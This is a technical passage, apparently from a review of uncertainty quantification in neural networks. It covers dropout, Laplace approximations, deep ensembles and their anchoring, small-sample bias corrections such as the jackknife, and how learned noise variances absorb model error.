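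Switching off one unit matters much less in a network with many units, and new examples, unlike copies, can change the trained weights. Osband and colleagues call their own lemma somewhat contrived. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that the epistemic term from dropout fell when they trained a network on more images of handwritten digits. The dropout spread can therefore shrink with more data, but the lemma means that nothing guarantees it will shrink at the right rate. Some later versions learn the dropout rate from the data, which improves the approximation, though Osband and colleagues note that there is no guarantee on the remaining error.

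### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network with weights $w^*$, at a peak of the posterior. It fits a normal distribution centered at $w^*$, using the curvature of the log posterior to set the covariance $\Sigma$. The variance is small in directions where a small change to the weights makes the fit much worse, and large in directions where the fit barely changes.

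A practitioner can fit a Laplace approximation after training, but the full covariance matrix of a million weights has a trillion entries. Common versions therefore keep only the variances or treat each layer separately. They also simplify the curvature calculation by ignoring the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2021), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, show that this simplification amounts to replacing the network with a straight-line approximation in its weights:

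$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; w) = f(x; w^*) + g(x)^{\top}(w - w^*)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at $w^*$. Immer and colleagues argue that predictions should use this linear version too. Running the original network with the sampled weights can give badly wrong predictions.

They demonstrate the problem with a two-weight classifier whose score is $f = 5\tanh(wx + b)$. If training gives $w = 2$ and $b = 0$, the score at $x = 1$ is 4.82 and the probability of the positive class is 0.99. A draw with $w = -0.4$ reverses the classes and lowers that probability to 0.13. With the same draw, the linear version gives a score of 3.97 and a probability of 0.98. The two procedures therefore produce very different amounts of disagreement from the same weight samples.

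In Immer and colleagues' example, 100,000 draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed that the true posterior was lopsided. The symmetric normal distribution extended into a region where the posterior had almost no probability, and weights sampled from that region produced the bad predictions. The linear version closely resembled the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result.

With the linear version, the epistemic variance of the output is $g(x)^{\top}\Sigma\, g(x)$, which can be calculated without sampling. But the Laplace approximation's normal distribution covers only the weights near one trained network. It leaves out any other region of weights that fits the data equally well but predicts something different.

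### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble can reach several such regions because each network starts from different random weights. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this for ensembles' strong results in comparisons of methods. However, an ensemble samples the outcomes of training, and ordinary training does not reach each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, by Robin Young, mainly argues that more training data need not remove epistemic uncertainty. It also contains two theorems about how far ensemble disagreement can depart from the correct epistemic term, and these concern how the networks are trained.

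The example for the first theorem has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A hidden fair coin flip determines whether the label at input 1 is positive with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The training data contain only input 0, where the labels are random and independent of the flip. Someone who knows these rules should therefore consider 0.9 and 0.1 equally plausible at input 1. This matches seafloor patch A, so the mutual information is again 0.368 nats.

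Young considers networks that learn from many such problems, each with its own hidden flip. Each network receives a small dataset as part of its input and learns to predict a new label. Since it cannot tell which way the flip went, it minimizes its average penalty by predicting 0.5. As training improves, every network in the ensemble converges on 0.5, and patch A starts to look like patch B. The disagreement disappears, although the hidden flip is as uncertain as before.

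The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the ideal averaged prediction, and no other prediction has as low an expected penalty.
- Longer training brings each network arbitrarily close to that prediction, whatever its random start.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all the networks agree.

Disagreement then tends to zero for an ensemble of any size. In ten repeats of an experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the example. The mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after very brief training to 0.00035 nats after long training, while the correct value was 0.368 nats throughout. The early figure reflected the random starting weights, so even it was not a partial measurement of the hidden flip.

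An ordinary deep ensemble learns from one dataset and does not see many versions of the problem, so this theorem does not directly apply to it. Young's second theorem is closer to that case, but it covers only linear models. It assumes noiseless data from a linear function, more weights than data points, and training by gradient descent in infinitely small steps until the squared error is zero. The starting weights are independent normal draws with variance $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is now the scale of the starting weights, unrelated to Depeweg and colleagues' setting. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input $x$ is then

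$$\alpha^2\, \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that no combination of training inputs can produce. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so they keep their random starting values.

For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and its only training example has the inputs $(1, 0)$ and the outcome 3. Training sets $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ where it started. For the inputs $(1, 1)$, the prediction is 3 plus the starting value of $w_2$, so the ensemble's variance is $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. That is 0.01 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 1 if $\alpha$ is 1, even though both ensembles fit the data perfectly. With a normal prior of standard deviation 0.5 for each weight, the correct epistemic variance would be 0.25, which is 25 times the first ensemble's variance and a quarter of the second's.

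A prior with standard deviation $\tau$ gives a correct variance of $\tau^2 \lVert Px \rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Young tested the formula with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 models per ensemble. Its median error was 1.9% over starting scales spanning a factor of about 300.

The formula also shows that disagreement within such an ensemble is zero where the data determine the prediction and grows with the part of the input that the data leave undetermined. If $\alpha$ is wrong by a constant factor, the model still ranks inputs correctly by their epistemic variance, but it gets the size of the epistemic term wrong, and therefore its share of the total.

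### Anchoring an ensemble to the prior

If $\alpha$ equals $\tau$ in Young's linear model, the ensemble's members are exact posterior samples. Osband and colleagues had already shown how to achieve this without relying on the starting weights, and for noisy data as well. For each member, one adds fresh random noise to the training outcomes and draws a set of weights $\tilde w$ from the prior. Training then minimises

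$$\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - f(x_i; w)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\, \lVert w - \tilde w \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the outcome with its added noise, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ is the prior variance. The second term pulls each member towards its own random anchor. Ordinary weight decay pulls every member towards zero instead. In the two-weight example, it would bring $w_2$ to zero in all of them and leave no disagreement at all.

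Osband and colleagues prove that each solution is an exact posterior sample if the model is linear and both the noise and the prior are normal. For example, if a single weight has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the only measurement is 2 at $x = 1$ with a noise variance of 1, the correct posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The formula averages the noisy measurement and the anchor, which each have a variance of 1, so its result also has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Leaving out either source of randomness would halve the variance.

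For neural networks, Osband and colleagues recommend a variant in which each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. The members' predictions agree where there are data, and the random networks keep them apart elsewhere. The guarantee for linear models no longer holds because these networks are not linear. However, *Scalable Bayesian optimization with high-dimensional outputs using randomized prior networks* (2023) cites a study in which such ensembles matched the posterior approximation of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a fraction of the computation.

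Young accepts that anchored ensembles can be posterior samples but points out that practitioners usually do not anchor them. Under the conditions of the first theorem, anchoring would not restore disagreement among the networks, because unlimited training examples would outweigh any anchor and each network would still learn the averaged prediction.

### Larger networks often disagree less

The width of the network also affects the epistemic term. Fellaji and Pennerath tested ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with 30 draws, using networks with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits, the mutual information fell as the layers became wider, without a loss of accuracy. They had expected the predictions of wider networks to differ more, since more weights should allow more ways of fitting the same data.

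On CIFAR-10, wide networks trained on few photographs disagreed very little, although they were expected to disagree the most. Their mutual information was even lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, so using it to detect unfamiliar images worked worse than guessing. With very little data, the networks may agree because they are barely trained and all spread their probability over the ten classes. The high aleatoric term that Wimmer and colleagues found with 1% of CIFAR-10 fits this explanation.

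Rügamer's results show that additional weights may not make the predictions differ, because the weights may only provide more ways to represent the same function.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones and averages their predictions internally. Predictions from several large networks would then vary less than predictions from several smaller ones, because each is already an average. For example, if independent networks have an epistemic variance of 0.20, averages of ten such networks have a variance of 0.02.

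When a sampling method understates the disagreement between networks, the missing disagreement moves into the aleatoric term. Suppose half the networks predict 0.9 for a seafloor patch and half predict 0.1, as the two draws did for patch A. If each weight sample gives the average prediction of two randomly chosen networks, a quarter of the samples predict 0.9, half predict 0.5 and a quarter predict 0.1. The total entropy is still 0.693 nats, but the mutual information falls from 0.368 to 0.184, and the aleatoric term rises from 0.325 to 0.509.

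Kirsch proved that the disagreement between explicit groups of networks vanishes as the groups grow, and confirmed the effect by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups of 1 to 12. With larger groups, mutual information fell and became somewhat worse at detecting unfamiliar images. When Kirsch widened single networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information also fell, but detection improved slightly, so a smaller epistemic term can still rank inputs well.

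The evidence that single networks average internally is weaker. Kirsch found ten subsets of one wide network's weights that each classified digits well, and they disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. But the search rewarded subsets for being different, so some disagreement was expected. Kirsch also notes that the result is consistent with internal averaging but doesn't prove it.

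In another test, Kirsch took pretrained image classifiers, removed the step that averages over different parts of the image, and treated the separate predictions as an ensemble, with mixed results. The predictions use the same weights on different parts of the image, so their differences may reflect the image's content rather than uncertainty about the weights.

Kirsch also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks as showing that all random starts lead to the same function. This seems to conflict with Young's second theorem. Such wide networks behave like linear models in their weights, and training a linear model leaves the starting values unchanged wherever the data do not constrain them. Disagreement between the trained networks would disappear only if the random part of the starting function were negligible.

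### Language models

Most of these methods are impractical for large language models. Grünefeld and colleagues note that an ensemble requires training several models, dropout requires a suitable architecture, and a Laplace approximation requires training data that developers rarely release.

One way to reduce the computation is to sample only the weights of an adapter, a small addition to a model that developers train while leaving the original weights fixed. A common kind adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and ensembles all work on adapter weights. But every sample shares the same original model, so the epistemic term covers only uncertainty about what the adapter should have learned from its training data.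 A mistake that the original model makes in every sample doesn't increase this term.

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid sampling. They use the linear approximation from the Laplace method, but assume that all the weights are independent and have the same variance. The epistemic variance of a predicted probability is then proportional to $\lVert g \rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass.

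On small artificial problems, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.99 with the epistemic variance from Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A more detailed covariance can be worse when the original training data are unavailable. Estimating it from substitute texts on one subject made the model look too certain about that subject. The simpler assumption behind this estimate avoids that bias but leaves the common variance unknown, so the estimate can rank inputs but cannot determine what share of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

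Asking the same model a question many times takes even less compute, but it doesn't sample the weights. Suppose a model gives the year 1912 a probability of 0.6 and 1915 a probability of 0.4. Out of a hundred answers, about 60 will be 1912 and 40 will be 1915. These answers all come from $p(y \mid x, w)$, so their spread estimates its entropy, 0.673 nats, which belongs to the aleatoric term. With one set of weights, the epistemic term is zero no matter how little the model learned about the question. A second weight sample might give 1912 a probability of 0.95, but repeating the question with the first set of weights would not reveal this.

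Varied answers can still be a useful warning, because a model may have learned to spread its probability over several answers when it lacks the relevant facts, just as Young's networks learned to predict 0.5. But a question with several correct answers can produce the same variation, and repeating the question does not distinguish the two cases.

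## How many weight samples are needed

Even a perfect sampler gives only finitely many draws. Training each member of a deep ensemble takes a lot of compute, so these ensembles usually have only five to ten members, as Wimmer and colleagues note. With so few draws, the usual formulas underestimate the epistemic term on average, and any single estimate can be far too high or too low by chance.

### Too small on average

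Let $V$ be the variance of the mean prediction over the whole approximate posterior. If we knew the posterior's true mean, the average squared distance of the draws from it would equal $V$ on average. In practice we measure distances from the average of the same $T$ draws, which misses the true mean by a random error with variance $V/T$. The draws are closer to their own average than to the true mean, so

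$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2\Big] = V - \frac{V}{T} = \frac{T-1}{T}\,V$$

With five draws, the epistemic term is a fifth too small on average. Dividing by $T-1$ instead of $T$ removes the bias. In the example with four distance estimates, the squared differences add up to 0.80, so dividing by 3 instead of 4 raises the epistemic term from 0.20 to 0.267 and the total variance from 0.515 to 0.582.

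The 0.267 estimates the variance among all the networks the method could have produced, not only the four in the example. Published work uses both formulas. Gillis and Trappenberg give the one that divides by the number of networks, and *Uncertainty in AI-driven Monte Carlo simulations* (2025) uses the unbiased one for its deep ensemble.

### Random error

If the draws' means are normally distributed, the standard error of the corrected estimate, relative to the true variance, is $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate:

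| Draws | Shortfall when dividing by $T$ | Relative standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 47% | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 50 | 2% | 20% | 0.70 to 1.55 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.83 to 1.23 |

For the four distance estimates, the interval runs from 0.086 to 3.7 square metres. Correcting the bias is therefore worthwhile, but most of the error remains. The aleatoric term is an ordinary average, so having few draws does not bias it, and it often varies less than the epistemic term. In the example, it is 0.315 with a standard error of 0.071, or 23%.

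The random error can be much larger when the means are not normally distributed. Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* that for many draws the squared relative error is about $(\kappa-1)/T$. Here $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. If one network in twenty puts the surface at the wall and the rest put it at the glass door, the kurtosis is about 18, and the relative error is still 58% with fifty draws. With five draws, there is a 77% chance that none comes from the minority, in which case the estimated epistemic term is zero.

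*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives unbiased estimates of both the epistemic and aleatoric parts from two weight samples. For a single output, an unbiased variance estimate from two normally distributed samples has a relative standard error of 141%. The paper's network outputs many quantiles of the outcome, 50 in its illustration. If these outputs are uncorrelated, averaging over them shrinks the error toward zero as their number grows. But when a weight sample shifts the whole predicted distribution, all the quantiles move together, and averaging helps much less.

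Dividing by $T-1$ also fails to correct calculations that divide by the epistemic variance. Some researchers rescale an ensemble's variance by a factor $\alpha^2$, the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance on a validation set. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that this average is biased for small ensembles. Variances that happen to come out very small produce enormous ratios, which pull the average up. The paper's corrected formula is

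$$\alpha^2 = -\frac{1}{T} + \frac{T-3}{T-1}\cdot(\text{average ratio})$$

For five networks whose variance needs no rescaling, the average ratio would be about 2.4, which the formula converts to the correct value of 1. The formula needs at least four networks.

### When each mean is itself an estimate

Each network so far has returned its mean directly, but Depeweg and colleagues use nested loops to estimate it by averaging several noisy outputs from the same weights. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) does the same with diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise from a random one. A second network generates sets of weights for the diffusion model, and each set produces many images. The epistemic term is the variance of the average image across sets of weights.

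Averaging $L$ sampled outputs per weight draw leaves random error in each average, which inflates the epistemic term to $V + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/L$, where $V$ is the true epistemic variance and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the mean noise variance. If $V$ is 0.20 and the mean noise variance is 0.315, ten outputs per draw give 0.20 + 0.0315 = 0.2315 on average, even with the division by $T-1$.

More draws of the weights do not reduce this leak, but it can be subtracted. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, describes an unbiased estimator by Sun and colleagues. With the same number of outputs for every draw, it becomes

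$$\hat V = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t^2$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the average of draw $t$'s outputs and $s_t^2$ is their variance, computed with $L-1$. In the example, this subtracts 0.0315 and returns 0.20 on average. Zhang and Chen print the same correction without the factor $1/L$, which would subtract ten times too much here and make the result negative. The correct version can also come out negative by chance when the true variance is small. Replacing such values with zero makes the estimate too large on average.

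The leak matters most when the noise is large and the networks disagree little. If the aleatoric variance is ten times the epistemic variance, the epistemic term is still 40% too large with the 25 roll-outs per draw that Depeweg and colleagues used. As more training data bring the networks into agreement, the uncorrected term levels off at $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/L$ instead of approaching zero. An active-learning program could then keep choosing noisy inputs on which the networks already agree.

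Climate research has the same problem. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five AI climate models, each run five times from different starting conditions. For monthly temperatures near the ground, the variance between runs of the same model was 2.37 K², and the variance between the models' averages was 0.73 K². Because each average covers five runs, variation between runs adds about 2.37/5 = 0.47 K² to the second figure, so it may account for more than half of the apparent disagreement between models. Landsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the usual calculation overestimates model uncertainty in small samples, and report that a corrected calculation gives smaller values but that physics-based models still disagree more than AI models.

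When drawing new weights takes no more computation than producing another output from the same weights, the runs can be divided between the two to minimise the error. For the uncorrected estimate, Zhang and Chen find that the number of draws should grow with the two-thirds power of the total number of runs, and the number of outputs per draw with its cube root. With variances of 0.20 and 0.315 and normally distributed means, their formula divides 1,000 runs into about 74 draws with 13 or 14 outputs each. With the correction, the number of outputs per draw can stay fixed, and all additional runs can go to new draws. This advice suits Monte Carlo dropout but not deep ensembles, where each new draw means training another network.

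### Mutual information and the jackknife

The estimate of mutual information is also too small on average. The average entropy of the draws is unbiased, but the entropy of their averaged prediction is biased downwards because entropy is concave, so random errors in the averaged probabilities lower it more than they raise it. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the average shortfall equals the expected KL divergence from the average prediction of the $T$ draws to the average prediction over the whole weight distribution.

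Suppose half of all possible networks predict 0.9 for seafloor patch A and the other half predict 0.1, so the true mutual information is again 0.368 nats. Two randomly drawn networks agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and otherwise give 0.368, so the average estimate is 0.184. With five draws, the average is 0.300, which is 19% too low. Kirsch likewise distinguishes the mutual information of a particular ensemble from that of the distribution its members come from.

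No constant factor like $T/(T-1)$ corrects this bias for all predictions. Christensen and colleagues use the *jackknife*, which measures how much the estimate changes when each draw in turn is left out:

$$\hat I_{\text{JK}} = T\,\hat I_T - \frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat I_{-t}$$

Here $\hat I_T$ uses all the draws and $\hat I_{-t}$ uses all but draw $t$. If the bias is roughly proportional to one over the number of draws, both terms have the same bias and the subtraction removes it. For the variance, the jackknife is exactly equivalent to dividing by $T-1$ instead of $T$.

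Suppose three of five draws give reef a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. Their mutual information is 0.355. Leaving out one of the three gives 0.368, and leaving out one of the two gives 0.286, so the average over the five omissions is 0.335. The jackknife estimate is 5 × 0.355 − 4 × 0.335, or about 0.435. This is higher than the true value of 0.368, but over all possible sets of five draws the jackknife estimate averages 0.374, much closer to the true value than the uncorrected average of 0.300.

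The jackknife needs no further runs of the networks, but with very few draws it can return impossible values. If two draws give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one of two classes, it doubles their mutual information to 0.736 nats, above the maximum of 0.693 for two classes. Christensen and colleagues caution that the jackknife may not remove the bias with few draws, particularly for probabilities near 0 or 1.

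### Values that a few draws cannot produce

Christensen and colleagues also examine which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic terms the entropy formulas can return. With $T$ draws and $C$ classes, the epistemic term cannot exceed $\log(\min(C, T))$, because it equals the information a label gives about which draw produced it, and there are only $T$ draws. For a single label among 1,000 classes, five draws therefore limit the epistemic term to 1.61 nats, the same limit as for a whole sentence, while 1,000 or more draws would allow up to 6.91 nats.

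If all five networks are completely certain, the epistemic term can also take only a few values below this limit. With two classes, their predictions can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The aleatoric term is zero, so the epistemic term must be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats.

The simplest case with a gap is two draws and two classes. Let one network be certain of the first class and let the other give the second class a probability $s$. Writing $h(s)$ for the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities $s$ and $1-s$, we get

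$$\text{aleatoric} = \tfrac{1}{2}h(s), \qquad \text{total} = h(s/2)$$

As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the networks go from full agreement to full disagreement:

| $s$ | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.163 | 0.036 | 0.199 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.216 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 | 0.163 | 0.526 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

This curve gives the smallest possible aleatoric term for each total. When the aleatoric term is 0.163, no pair of predictions gives an epistemic term between 0.036 and 0.526. With more draws, similar curves connect the points where every network is certain. Along each curve, one network's prediction moves from one class to the other while the rest stay certain, so the aleatoric term is $h(s)/T$, which is at most $\log(2)/T$. This bound is 0.347 nats for two draws, 0.139 for five and 0.014 for fifty.

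Christensen and colleagues prove the upper limit, the values possible when every network is certain, and the bound of $\log(2)/T$ on the curves. They also prove that the curves form the edge of the impossible region, but only for two classes, with any number of draws. If two networks are both undecided, moving their probabilities apart by equal amounts keeps the average probability the same but lowers the average entropy, so at most one network can be undecided when the aleatoric term is smallest. For three or more classes, it is still a conjecture that the curves form the edge, though their simulations support it.

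Using few draws severely limits the epistemic share that can be measured for confident predictions. Suppose the averaged prediction gives the second of two classes a probability of 0.002, so the total uncertainty is 0.0144 nats. With five draws, the epistemic share can be at most 22%, which happens when four networks give that class no probability and the fifth gives it 0.01. With fifty draws, the share could reach 55%. In the full posterior, it could be 100%, if one network in 500 were certain of the second class and the rest were certain of the first.

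More generally, with five draws and two classes, the aleatoric term must exceed the epistemic term whenever the averaged probability of one class is above about 93%. With fifty draws, the threshold is about 99.9%. A low aleatoric term is not enough for this to hold. The networks must also be confident in the same class, because networks that are certain of different classes have a large epistemic term and no aleatoric term.

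### Experiments with more draws and larger networks

Christensen and colleagues tested these limits with image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 to 41 million weights, using deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, and treated the last three classes of each as unfamiliar. The trained networks' predictions stayed within the region that the conjecture allows.

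Adding networks to an ensemble made both the epistemic and aleatoric terms better at detecting unfamiliar images, and the epistemic share of the total grew. Christensen and colleagues describe this as reducing epistemic collapse, in which the epistemic term shrinks as networks get larger. However, after the jackknife correction, the average epistemic term stayed mostly flat as the ensemble grew, except when there were fewer draws than classes. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from larger ensembles measuring the same disagreement with less bias.

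Larger networks gave smaller values for both terms, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. They were also more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images, but the aleatoric term often detected these images better than the epistemic term. The limits on confident predictions help explain the falling share, because larger networks make such predictions more often. Christensen and colleagues do not consider these limits the only cause. Another could be averaging inside large networks, as Kirsch proposes.

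### The usual ensemble of five

The preference for about five networks comes mainly from tests of prediction and detection. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried 5 to 15 networks. Five networks did considerably better than one, and using more than ten helped little.

Later tests also mostly found little benefit from using ten networks instead of four or five. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), ensembles were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and tested on detecting pictures of house numbers. Ensembles of five networks scored 82.9 out of 100, and ensembles of ten scored 82.6. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), going from five to ten networks raised one ensemble method's detection scores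 by only 0.007 to 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) found that epistemic estimates from four models were generally about as useful as those from ten on a question-answering task.

These results are compatible with a standard error of 71% because detection depends only on how the inputs rank. Dividing every variance by $T$ instead of $T-1$ doesn't change the ranking, and random errors matter little when the epistemic terms of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are far apart. If the means are normally distributed and the errors for the two inputs are independent, five draws rank two inputs in the wrong order about 10% of the time when one has four times the true epistemic variance of the other. When it has only twice the variance, five draws get the order wrong 26% of the time, and fifty draws are needed to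 reduce that to about 1%.

Five networks are therefore often enough to detect very unfamiliar inputs, but too few to establish that a particular prediction is 40% epistemic or to apply a fixed threshold to its variance. Averaging over a large test set reduces the random error only somewhat, because every input shares the same five networks, and it does not remove the bias. Comparisons between ensembles of different sizes therefore need the correction even if they use only these averages.

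With Monte Carlo dropout, 200 draws are usually feasible and would bring the relative error down to about 10%. But the draws estimate the spread of the dropout distribution, which may itself be wrong. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) found that more dropout draws improved accuracy but hardly affected detection of unfamiliar images, whereas adding networks to a deep ensemble generally improved detection, with diminishing returns.

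## How the network learns the noise term

The network outputs the noise variances $\sigma_t^2$, but the training data contain only outcomes, not noise levels, so the network has to learn the variances from its own errors. The aleatoric term therefore measures all the variation the model fails to fit, including variation that isn't random.

### The loss for the noise output

Kendall and Gal train the mean and the noise together, using the negative logarithm of the normal density as the loss. If the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of the noise variance, $s = \log\sigma^2$, the loss for one training point is, up to a constant,

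$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

The first term divides the squared residual, $(y-\mu)^2$, by twice the noise variance, so predicting more noise reduces this term for a given error. The $\tfrac{1}{2}s$ term grows with the predicted noise, which stops the network from predicting unlimited noise everywhere. For a distance estimate that is wrong by 0.5 metres, the loss is 1.00 with a noise variance of 0.05, −0.19 with 0.25 and 0.13 with 1. The network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

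The best of these three variances, 0.25, equals the squared residual. More generally, suppose many outcomes share one input and their mean squared residual is $R$. The average loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}R + \tfrac{1}{2}s$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is zero when $e^s = R$, so the best noise variance is the mean squared residual. Real datasets seldom repeat an input exactly, so the network in effect averages over similar inputs.

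If the true mean at input $x$ is $f(x)$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2(x)$, the expected squared residual of a new outcome is

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yi and Bessa (2026) prove that the learned noise variance equals the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. This holds for any trained mean, whether the network learns the noise output at the same time or afterwards. For example, if the true noise variance is 0.09 and the predicted distance is off by 0.4 metres, the learned noise variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A perfect prediction with a true noise variance of 0.25 would give the same value.

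### Model error counted as noise

Suppose outcomes follow $x^2$ plus noise with variance 0.01, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model is a straight line with one constant noise variance. The parabola is symmetric, so the best line is horizontal, at 1/3, the average of $x^2$. The squared gap between the two averages $1/5 - 1/9 \approx 0.089$. With unlimited data, the learned noise variance is therefore about 0.099, and nine tenths of it is model error.

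The epistemic term doesn't reveal the problem, because it shrinks as more data determine the best line more precisely. With 1,000 training points and a broad prior, the epistemic standard deviation at $x = 1$ is about 0.02, but the prediction there is 0.33 instead of 1. With unlimited data, the epistemic term is zero and the error is the same.

Checking the total uncertainty on average may not reveal it either. The model's 95% intervals contain about 96% of all outcomes, but only about 31% of those at $x = 1$.

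Classifiers can make the same mistake. Suppose a label is positive exactly when $x$ is below −0.5 or above 0.5, and the model is a logistic regression, whose score is a straight line in $x$. Its best fit predicts a probability of 0.5 everywhere. With unlimited data, the aleatoric term is 0.693 nats and the epistemic term is zero, even though the labels contain no randomness.

A large neural network could represent both of these functions, but Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that such networks still make systematic errors, because training data are finite and regularisation (such as weight decay or early stopping) smooths the fit. They trained ensembles of ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly where the noise is low. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, made similar predictions and included the misfit in their noise estimates.

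With 500 training points, the ensemble's mean was off by 0.100 on average, while its epistemic variance averaged 0.004, a standard deviation of about 0.06. In the same test, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.6, several times its average error of 0.129, so a low epistemic term is not inevitable. But it also overestimated the noise by far more than the ensemble did.

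The aleatoric term can also include the disagreement between weight samples. If each sample's noise output matches that sample's own expected squared residual, averaging the formula above over the samples gives

$$\text{aleatoric term} = \sigma^2 + (f-\bar\mu)^2 + \text{epistemic term}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the predictive mean. The total uncertainty then counts the epistemic term twice. For example, suppose four networks predict distances of 2.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.8 metres, the true mean is 2.2 and the true noise variance is 0.10. Their noise outputs would be 0.14, 0.14, 0.46 and 0.46, which average 0.30. Adding the epistemic term of 0.20 gives a total of 0.50, although the expected squared error of the predictive mean is only 0.10.

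In practice the overlap is usually smaller, because each network learns its noise output from training points, where it has already fitted the outcomes. Far from the training data there are no residuals to learn from, so the network extrapolates its noise output.

### Memorised labels

A network flexible enough to reproduce its training labels underestimates the noise. Suppose the true noise variance of a distance is 0.09 m², but the network matches every training label to within a centimetre. The noise variance that minimises the loss is then 0.0001 m², which gives a loss of −4.1 per point. Matching the labels to within a millimetre lowers the loss to −6.4.

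Yi and Bessa show that this loss has no minimum for a single training point. The best mean equals the label, which makes the residual zero, and the loss then keeps falling as the predicted noise shrinks.

A new measurement at the same input would expose the error, because it would differ from the memorised label by the noise in both measurements, which has a combined variance of 0.18. The typical gap is therefore about 0.42 metres, or 42 predicted standard deviations. An ensemble wouldn't help at this input, because networks that have all memorised the same label agree with one another, so both uncertainty terms are close to zero.

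Partial memorisation has a milder effect. For a correct linear model with $p$ weights, fitted by least squares to $N$ points, the mean squared residual on the training data averages $\sigma^2(1-p/N)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the true noise variance. With 50 weights and 100 points, the estimated noise variance is on average half the true value.

Regularisation is the usual defence against memorisation, but it causes the systematic errors that Jiménez and colleagues describe. The noise estimate is too small when regularisation is too weak and too large when it is too strong. Comparing the predicted noise with squared residuals on held-out data detects memorisation, but model error inflates those residuals just as it inflates the noise output.

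### Why training can neglect badly fitted points

Learning the mean and the noise together can also make the mean worse. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a sine wave, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood still fitted the wave poorly after ten million updates. The same network trained with squared error reached the best possible mean after about 100,000 updates.

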